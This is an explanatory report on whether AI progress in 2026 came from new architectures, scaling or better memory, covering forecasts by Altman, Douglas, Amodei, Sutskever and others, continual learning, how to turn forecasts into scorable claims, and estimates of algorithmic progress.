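# Whether AI progress in 2026 came from new architectures, from scaling or from better memory

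## The forecasts made for 2026 and the terms they use

Large language models are programs that produce text and code by predicting it piece by piece. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them. The most capable models at a given date, called frontier models, have improved quickly since 2020. Researchers disagree about what drives the improvement, and forecasts made toward the end of 2025 for the year ahead reflected that disagreement. Some people in the field expected AI systems to gain lasting memory. Others thought further progress would need new ideas, perhaps including new model designs. A third group expected most of the progress to keep coming from more computing power and many small improvements.

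The forecasters use the same terms, but loosely. "Memory" in particular can mean a database of old chats or a change in the model itself, and readers who confuse the two will misjudge where the forecasters disagree.

### How a model learns, and why it stops

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, equates learning with adjusting the weights. This definition is narrow, but it helps distinguish learning from much of what companies sell as memory, which doesn't change the weights.

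A model's architecture specifies which layers it has and how information passes between them. The leading models of 2025 used versions of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then reworks these lists. The transformer's characteristic operation is attention, which lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. For each token, the layer computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to get a score for each, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values,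 d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax converts the scores into proportions. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

Developers train such a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a large corpus of text. Post-training teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and adjusts the weights to make them more likely. Both stages use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used for training, experiments or running a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, so a network that uses all of its 100 billion weights on each of 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Scaling means improving models by using more compute and data with known methods.

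After training, a model can draw only on its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. By early 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer; two million tokens is about 25 novels. Models can learn from text in the window without any change to their weights. For example, a user can correct one paragraph of a draft and get a better next one. But long windows take a lot of memory, because a transformer stores the keys and values of every token it has read. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that this store grows in proportion to the text and soon takes up more memory than all of the model's weights.

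When developers release a model, they normally freeze its weights. The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads what it knows across all its weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite something old, often suddenly. Researchers first saw this in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large models. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing some of the old text into the new training, so Transformer overstates the matter when it says that an update means retraining on everything, though the same article describes this workaround. Freezing the weights also helps security, because if every conversation could change them, hostile users could teach a model bad habits and well-meaning ones could erode its earlier training. A model that changed after release might also no longer be the one that passed the safety tests, and many methods of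 evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model, as the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes.

Companies can work around a model's frozen weights. One way is external memory, which consists of notes, summaries or databases that software stores outside the weights and reads back into the context window. This is how Claude can seem to remember a user. Another way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones and suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Continual learning is more demanding because the model must learn lastingly from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. In the strict sense, the term means updating the weights.

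### The forecasts about memory

In December 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Big Technology Podcast that no human has "infinite, perfect memory" but that AI definitely would. He had in mind an assistant that knows every word its user has said and every document they have written. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* presented this as a forecast of the next breakthrough, which OpenAI was working to reach in 2026. The word "breakthrough" and the year are the newspaper's paraphrase. In the direct quotations, Altman calls present memory "still very crude, very early" and gives no date.

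*I Spoke With Sam Altman* (Kantrowitz, 2025), the interviewer's own account, reads more like a product plan. It describes a ChatGPT that could recall decisions a user had asked about, consider how they turned out and advise on the next one. A user with years of stored history would find it hard to switch to a competitor. None of this requires new weights; a large enough store of notes with good search might be enough. Altman did not present memory as a substitute for scaling. In the same conversation, he said that he expected models with significant gains over GPT-5.2 in the first quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI had always been in a "compute deficit".

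Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the bolder prediction that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the quote to the No Priors podcast, which released *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025) on December 19 with short predictions from founders and researchers, including Douglas. Transformer also quotes the prediction but doesn't define "satisfying" or give any argument from Douglas for the date. The missing definition matters more, because a system that keeps good notes might satisfy one listener but not another who expects a model to retrain itself every night.

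Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, where Douglas works, had already voiced a milder form of the same optimism. Amodei said in an interview that there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer dates the remark to August 2025, but the interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribes, premiered on July 30. Amodei said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and that it gave way to reinforcement learning plus letting the model write its thoughts down. Models already learn within the context window, and Amodei saw no reason in principle why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. For learning that does change the weights, Amodei sketched an inner loop, in which an agent learns during one episode, and an outer loop, in which it learns across many.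 Amodei concluded that the problem would "fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things", so the forecast is nearly as much about scaling as about memory.

Other writers expected memory to improve without depending on any single advance. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, predicts that better note-taking, summaries and retrieval from long contexts will make a mundane version of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such scaffolding might be enough for any practical purpose, much as airplanes fly without flapping their wings, though it concedes that the underlying model stays frozen.

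### The forecasts that called for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known version of this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast on November 25, 2025. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research from 2026 onward. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) paraphrases him as giving these dates "plus or minus a few years". He expects a return to research because he thinks models have a fundamental weakness, which is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He adds that even a very bright fifteen-year-old knows little and learns on the job, so continual learning should be part of the goal itself. Sutskever named 2026 as roughly the start of an era and did not promise a result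 by the end of that year.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described what is still needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system able to do the full range of mental work that people do. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (Bouchard, December 2025) picks out two items from a DeepMind podcast: continual learning and world models, which are internal simulations of how things in the world behave. In a Davos interview with Big Technology, which Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) lists under January 23, 2026, he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He named as candidates continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows that store only what is important, and better long-term planning. He also saw "plenty of headroom" in known techniques, so he expects them to keep improving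 AI, though they may not be enough for AGI. He did not say in either statement that a breakthrough would arrive in 2026.

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is more doubtful about language models in general. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes building machines around a world model that predicts abstract features of what will happen next, rather than a system that predicts the next word. It describes a way to reach human-like intelligence but gives no date for doing so.

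The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of predictions for the year. It predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that work on world models and on neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and classical approaches, "will escalate". The second prediction is safer than a forecast that these approaches will succeed, since it concerns only the amount of work on them. Both predictions rest on the belief that scaling has reached diminishing returns, which others outside the large companies shared. In *2026 Predictions*, by Yoon, Lewis and Heaton, Yoon expected a stock market correction to slow the building of data centers without stopping frontier research, partly because of a growing consensus that progress "from scaling alone" was slowing.

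Some of the new ideas at the time were memory systems. Google Research's Titans, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module updates its own weights during use when the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model fast layers that absorb new information immediately and slow layers that stay stable to prevent forgetting. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". According to the same article, Google's benchmarks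 did not test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful and estimated that a solution was three to five big papers away.

### The dispute over whether scaling is enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the Sutskever interview, had started much of this argument in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and was bothered that they didn't improve. He argued that human editors get better by noticing small things and working out what suits the audience, while a model loses its feel for a user's style when the session ends. He compared prompting to a saxophone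 school where each pupil plays once, leaves after the first mistake and is replaced by a new pupil with written notes on what went wrong. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the problem as Patel describes it "doesn't matter for the trajectory of AI progress that we are on". Lambert considers it a fascinating distraction because he thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". He expects continual learning proper to be solved eventually and to produce a new type of AI. Lambert regards present systems as AGI already, whereas Patel defines AGI as, for example, the ability to automate 95 percent of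 knowledge work, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as AGI.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel at greater length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that models would still have a transformational impact if they never improved past their mid-2025 level, because people would build their work around what the models can do. He also argues that much of what Patel finds lacking in the models could come from a combination of modest tricks: curated examples in the context window, stored memories, LoRA, periodic fine-tuning, and tools that the model writes for itself. If a coding agent undoes an old optimization because its summary left out the reason for it, the programmer can put the reason in a code comment. Mowshowitz expects AI to reach results similar to those of human learning by a different route, and was inclined to bet that it would do so before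 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he thinks people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. On that account, current models differ from people in degree. They judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also replied, giving even odds on flexible online learning by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

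Amodei's position is close to Mowshowitz's. He asked listeners of the Big Technology Podcast to imagine ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could never read another textbook, and said they would still make many breakthroughs. But he did not expect progress to come from scale alone, and said each new version of Claude comes with improvements to the architecture, the data and the training methods. He also put the chance that models would stop improving within two years, for any reason, at 20 or 25 percent. In a second long interview, in 2026, he expected the equivalent of a data center full of geniuses within a few years and possibly within the year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

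Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models one skill at a time, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this would be wasted money if models were about to learn on the job. That doesn't necessarily follow, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it. Patel granted this for browsers and terminals, but not for the company-specific knowledge that most daily work requires. He thought the labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would count as real progress, but that human-level learning was another five to ten years off. He compared this to GPT-3, which showed in 2020 that learning within the context window could be powerful but left years of improvement still to make.

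### Where the forecasts conflict

Set side by side, most of these statements turn out to have different subjects.

| Forecaster | What the forecast concerns | Date attached |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | What a product will be able to recall | 2026, in a newspaper's paraphrase |
| Douglas | A research milestone: continual learning | 2026 |
| Amodei | How hard that milestone is | None |
| Sutskever | Where further progress must come from | 2026 onward, give or take a few years |
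| Hassabis | What AGI still requires | None |
| LeCun | The route to human-like intelligence | None |
| Marcus | The absence of AGI; more work on alternatives | 2026 and 2027; 2026 |
| Lambert | Whether progress depends on continual learning | None |
| Mowshowitz | Usefulness without it; human-like learning at work | None; before 2032 |
| Patel | A first version; human-level learning at work | 2026; even odds by 2032 |

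An assistant that recalls every document its user ever wrote could go on sale in 2026 with frozen weights. That would give Altman his product without resolving Patel's complaint. Models could also get much better during the year without any of the breakthroughs on Hassabis's list, since the list concerns what AGI requires rather than what can be achieved in twelve months.

Some of the conflicts are real. Lambert thinks scaling present systems will be enough, while Sutskever thinks they have a basic flaw that more scaling will not fix. Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about how much useful work a model can do without learning on the job. Douglas and Patel disagree about 2026 if "satisfying" means anything close to human level, but perhaps not if it means a useful first version, which Patel also expected.

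The proposed causes also overlap. A company that built Nested Learning into a frontier model would be changing both the model's memory and its architecture. If scaling solved continual learning, as Amodei expected, the people who bet on memory and the people who bet on compute could both fairly say they were right.

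## Turning the forecasts into claims that can be checked

Most of the forecasts for 2026 cannot be marked right or wrong as they stand. "Breakthrough", "solved" and "surprise" could each describe a research paper, a product or a large jump in ability, and few of the forecasters gave a probability. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) explains that commentators stay vague because events often surprise them and vagueness protects their credibility with people who share their views. Tetlock, a psychologist, runs forecasting tournaments in which participants must attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes and dates so that organizers can score the forecasts.

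### From a prediction to a checkable claim

Turning a forecast into a checkable claim means naming the outcome, defining each proposed cause, specifying what evidence would count, setting a date and attaching a probability.

To be checkable, the forecast "AI will have better memory" needs to name an outcome, such as "A frontier model on public sale updates its own weights from its users' corrections." Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend what they call Tetlock's clairvoyance test, in which someone who could see the future should be able to tell definitively whether the event happened. Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" fails the test because it doesn't specify who has to be satisfied.

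One product can combine a new architecture, more scale and better memory, so forecasters who bet on different causes have to define each cause and agree beforehand how to divide the credit.

It can be hard to tell what evidence would settle even a simple bet. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured animal products for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, so an arbiter had to decide.

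Ajeya Cotra's forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence are a good example of how to state a date and a probability. They run to 11:59 pm Pacific time on December 31, 2026. One is for the longest time horizon reported by the evaluator METR, meaning the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15. These forecasts are much easier to settle because none of them concerns the cause of progress. Even so, Cotra's earlier forecast for AI revenue in 2025 was about $17 billion, against a reported $30.5 billion, and Cotra suspects that part of the miss came from a baseline figure that was too low.

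A forecast about a cause can also be written as a claim that can be checked. In July 2025 the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters published *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, which gives about a 75 percent chance that a certain kind of language model would be released before February 1, 2026. The model would have to build on research into networks that learn continuously, rather than adapt or distill an existing transformer. It would also have to match OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 with at most a tenth as many weights. The essay is mainly about a model that constantly updates its weights, but it lists continual learning only among the "bonus points", so a small model with frozen weights could meet every condition. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such trivial pathways among the common faults of forecasting questions.

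Tight wording can make a broadly correct forecast count as wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors who see an event coming and still lose on a technicality. Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025), a question on a play-money prediction market, narrowed the forecast to one design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with fewer than 100 billion weights. A continuously learning model of another design would have confirmed the essay's forecast, but the answer would still have been "no". If the model's size stayed unclear, the question's creator would wait up to a month and then use the best available estimate. Questions about closed models need a rule like this because their developers often keep the architecture secret.

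### Three tests for an architectural breakthrough

An architectural breakthrough is a change of architecture that passes tests of size, adoption and novelty. The threshold for each test is a matter of judgment, so readers should know how changing it would affect the conclusion.

The compute-equivalent gain measures how many times more compute an old method would need to match a new one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. A reasonable bar is a gain of at least 3 over the best design in use at the end of 2025, measured at the compute of current frontier models. Most single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave gains of less than 2. They also cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute of notable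 models, which makes a threefold gain equivalent to about nine months of scaling.

Estimates of efficiency growth depend heavily on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same improvement. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

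A design can also pass the size test with a better scaling exponent. In a common formula, pretraining loss equals E + aC^(−α), where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes and α sets how fast the rest shrinks as compute C grows. If a new design has the same E and a larger exponent β, its compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). With exponents of 0.09 and 0.10, for example, the gain doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. A design with no advantage in a university's experiments could then be well ahead at a large company. The better exponent has to hold across a wide range of model sizes, because a fit to a few small models can give a larger exponent by chance.

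Lowering the minimum gain to 1.5 times would let in routine refinements, and raising it far enough would exclude nearly everything. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman's bet on a new architecture that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from LSTMs to transformers was about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

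A design passes the adoption test if a frontier model released by the end of 2026 uses it and a technical report, published weights or a clear statement from the developer shows this. The test requires a frontier model because otherwise a test model as small as Google's HOPE could qualify. It excludes rumors because the verdict would then depend on whom the reader believed. However, a company could use a new design in 2026 and reveal it years later, so a lack of evidence supports a verdict of "not shown" rather than "no".

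Novelty is the hardest to judge. The new part must be neither one that large language models used before 2026 nor a variant of one. A model can leave the transformer family and still fail this test. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer* gives a usable definition of that family, which includes any model that mixes information between tokens mainly through attention or variants of it that need less computation. Mamba falls outside because it carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. But Nvidia's Nemotron-H had already replaced most of its attention layers with Mamba blocks in 2025, so a frontier model that did the same in 2026 would be adopting a known part.

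That model could count under a looser novelty test. The Manifold market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* allows "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components", provided the result is clearly better in some important respect and about as good at most tasks. Traders put the chance at 28 percent in May 2026. One automated account raised its estimate to 75 percent because it judged that Mamba-3, released in March, met every criterion. Another trader told it to check the criteria again. Even the transformer would fail a much stricter test that excluded any idea found in an earlier publication, since translation models used attention before 2017.

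A similar wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush tests a different question, whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* put the chance at 64 percent in April 2026. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) had given nearly the same outcome a 98 percent chance. "Transformer-like" covers more than "transformer", so the wording should have made Manifold's figure higher. The dates or the participants more likely explain the gap. A transformer with a radically new memory module might still count as transformer-like, so Frankle could win even in a year with a breakthrough.

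### Sorting the hard cases

Mixture-of-experts is an architectural change that splits parts of the network into many "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the weights are idle at any moment. Leading models used it well before 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues take its gain to be about 2 from earlier literature. It therefore meets the criterion for adoption but not those for size and novelty. It would still fail on novelty if the size threshold were lowered.

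Sparse attention lets each token attend to a selected subset of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. This is a variant of attention, so it isn't novel enough to count as a new architecture, however useful it is. It saves a lot of compute on long documents but little on short ones, and a comparison of pretraining loss on short texts could fail to show the savings at all.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth about 10 times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. A gain that large would easily meet the size threshold. But it comes from reinforcement learning, which trains the same layers to work through a problem at length, so it counts as post-training. Defining "architecture" as any new method would make reasoning count as a breakthrough and greatly overstate the case for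 new architectures.

A memory module built into the network, as in Google's Titans, changes both architecture and memory. Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that the idea behind Google's later Nested Learning "was already around". That objection would matter under the strictest novelty test, but under the test set out above, such a module would still count as new to large models if one adopted it in 2026. The verdict would then depend on size and adoption. External memory doesn't count as a change of architecture, because the notes and the search software sit outside the network.

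*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares each new algorithm with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. It calls an advance compute-dependent if the large benefits appear only at the higher level. Such an advance is hard to credit to architecture or scaling alone, because the large benefits require both.

### What "driven by" can mean

A design could pass all three tests and still account for little of a year's progress. Saying that something "drove" progress may mean that it was present at the time, that the result would not have happened without it, or that it produced a share of the result. Presence is a very weak claim, since attention was present in every year of progress since 2017. Ilya Sutskever's view that scaling will not fix the basic flaw in current models is a claim about necessity, while the expectation that compute and small improvements would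 account for most of the progress is a claim about shares.

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 4 times the compute of the last one and a new architecture. If the architecture has the same effect as doubling compute at the old scale and tripling it at the new one, effective compute rises by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Logarithms can divide this increase into shares because they turn multiplication into addition, and they give each successive doubling equal credit.

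| How the gain is counted | Architecture's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | log 2 / log 12 = 28% | log 6 / log 12 = 72% |
| Architecture last | log 3 / log 12 = 44% | log 4 / log 12 = 56% |
| Average of both orders | 36% | 64% |

The 16 points between 28 and 44 percent appear only when the two changes are combined. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made assigns half of those points to each. Game theorists call each change's average contribution its Shapley value.

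In the same example, whether each change was necessary depends on how much effective compute a skill requires. If the skill appears at 10 times the old level, both changes were necessary, because the extra compute alone gives 4 times and the architecture alone gives 2. If it appears at 3 times, the extra compute was enough and the architecture was unnecessary, though the architecture's average share of the whole gain is still 36 percent.

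The average splits the joint gain equally, a convention that no experiment can show to be correct. The calculation also needs the old architecture's performance at the new scale, and companies have little reason to pay for a frontier-sized model they expect to be worse. Three causes can be added in six different orders, and their shares can change when someone merges two causes or splits one. Many small improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold one.

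Published estimates often depend on an unstated order. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually treat algorithmic progress as the part of progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. In the example above, this means dividing 12 by 4, which counts the architecture last and credits it with 3. When gains grow with scale, that method gives the architecture its largest possible share. The same paper suggests that because developers were scaling, they may have found algorithms that work best at large scale. If so, some of the architecture's share is an indirect effect of compute, and averaging over orders won't reveal it.

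With these definitions, the main expectations for 2026 can become claims that someone could settle.

| Expectation | Claim to check as of December 31, 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory as a product | A leading assistant reliably recalls any conversation or document its user has given it | Recall tests over months of records |
| Memory as learning | A frontier model updates its weights from experience after release and keeps its earlier skills | Developer's documentation; tests before and after |
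| Surprises in architecture | At least one new design passes on size, adoption and novelty | Technical reports; comparisons at equal loss |
| Compute and small improvements | Added compute has a larger average share of the year's gain than any single change of method | Compute estimates; trials that remove one change at a time |

A built-in memory module could make two of these claims true, but its share of the gain should be counted only once.

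### Scoring specific and vague forecasts

The claims still lack probabilities, and without them specific and vague forecasts can't be compared fairly. A forecast of one named breakthrough is wrong if the breakthrough doesn't work, arrives late or stays in the laboratory, while a forecast of "surprises" is right if any one of many things happens. Suppose there are 20 possible surprises, each with an independent 5 percent chance. Someone who names one of them should say 5 percent, while someone who predicts at least one should say 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The vaguer forecaster will be right far more often without knowing anything more. If nobody fixes the list or the tests in advance, it's easy to find something surprising in almost any year, so no outcome could refute the forecast.

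A scoring rule corrects for this by taking into account the stated probability as well as the outcome. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* (2026), a review of forecasts that had come due, contains an example. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Forecasts of 50 percent and 10 percent would have scored 0.25 and 0.01. Had a model succeeded, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.16, 0.25 and 0.81.

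Taylor found that the forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but added that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists. Their errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a typical researcher forecasts.

The Brier score is fair because exaggerating a probability worsens the expected score. If a forecaster states probability p for an event whose true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. The person who names a breakthrough does best by saying 5 percent, and the person who expects some surprise does best by saying 64 percent. The second term depends only on the question, and is about 0.05 for the named breakthrough and 0.23 for the surprise. Raw scores on different questions therefore can't show who is the better forecaster. To be compared, both people must answer the same question,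 or each score must be measured against a baseline for its own question.

The forecast of a continuously learning model nearly allows such a comparison. The forecaster said 75 percent, and traders on the narrower Manifold question said 9 percent in October 2025. A failure would give the forecaster a penalty of 0.56 and the traders 0.01; a success that met both sets of conditions would give them 0.06 and 0.83. Part of the gap between 75 and 9 percent is justified, because a narrower event should get a lower probability. Scoring also has to wait for the deadline. Taylor's review, posted on January 2, 2026, at first marked this forecast false, and the forecaster had to point out that it still had a month to run.

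Forecasts without numbers are harder to score, but *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* does it by inferring a probability from the wording and scoring that. However, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding numbers to the coarseness of everyday phrases made them less accurate. For the predictions about 2026, vague outcomes are a bigger problem than vague probabilities. If readers take Douglas's words to mean 80 percent, the forecast scores 0.04 if a useful first version of continual learning counts as "satisfying" and has arrived, but 0.64 if only human-level learning counts and that has not arrived.

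## Estimating how often new architectures have driven progress

An estimate of the probability of an architectural breakthrough in 2026 should start with how often such breakthroughs have happened. Since 2012, the basic architecture of language models has changed once, when transformers replaced LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. That is a low rate, but by one experimental estimate, the change accounts for most of the efficiency gained from better methods up to 2023.

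### What a new method is worth

The compute-equivalent gain f(C) from the previous section has a formal definition. If L_A(C) is the pretraining loss that method A reaches with compute C, the gain of a new method B over A satisfies

L_B(C / f(C)) = L_A(C).

If f(10¹⁸) = 5, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to match what the old one achieves with 10¹⁸. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the training procedure and the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

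In many estimates, f is a constant. If that is right, a developer can measure the gain on a small model and expect the same gain on a large one. But if f grows with C, the gain depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish the function f, which compares two methods at every scale, from its value at one level of compute, which they call a multiplier. The function can also be undefined, because a method whose loss levels off too early cannot match the other method with any amount of compute.

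### The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models and could use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they knew the loss on a standard test text, the publication date, the number of weights and the amount of training text. They started from an established scaling formula,

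L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is again the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In plain terms, the regression works out how much of the improvement larger models and more text would explain, and credits the rest to the passage of time.

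By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain, which later papers usually describe as covering 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that no comparison within their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Over the same period, the physical compute used for training grew about a millionfold, so even on this generous estimate, compute contributed more than better methods.

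They also estimated how much of the gain came from the transformer, by assuming that it lowers loss by a constant proportion. The best fit was 4.6 percent, equivalent to a 7.2-fold saving in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. But assuming a constant proportion largely determines in advance whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale, because it makes the advantage almost the same at every scale, 6.6-fold at 10²² operations and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵.

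Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection. The regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. This is false, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If a company with excellent methods can lead the field on a modest amount of data, it may not gather more. Because its models do well on little data, the regression underestimates how much data matters and attributes too much of the progress to time. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the regression instead attributes to data improvements that came from the methods.

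Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated the rate at 93 percent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was −0.5, and at 16.5 percent when it was +0.5. The exponent β is evidence of which case applies. Controlled experiments put it at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression puts it at about 0.04. A value that is too low inflates the estimated rate of progress, here by a factor of about nine.

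That correction applies to the exponential growth rate, so taken literally it would shrink a 22,000-fold gain over nine years to about threefold. This is hard to believe, because experiments on tiny models have since directly measured a larger gain. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass and acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, accepts the point as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* (2026). The 22,000-fold figure is best read as a sign that the gain was large, but it could be off by several powers of ten.

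### What the experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training old and new designs themselves. They began with ablations, undoing one improvement at a time to see how much worse the model got. Their baseline was a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, and they measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most improvements were small. The largest saving from an architectural change, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after attention to before it. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, saved 1.17. Outside the architecture, a better optimizer saved 1.67, while changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 1.05.

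These gains also overlap. Undoing four of the changes together, which roughly restores the original 2017 transformer, should have removed a 3.55-fold gain if the separate gains multiplied, but it removed only a 1.33-fold gain. The full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer shows the same overlap, with the 7.9-fold gain from the previous section against a predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model adapt to each other, so an old part does worse in a modern design than it did in the designs of its time. Adding up the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

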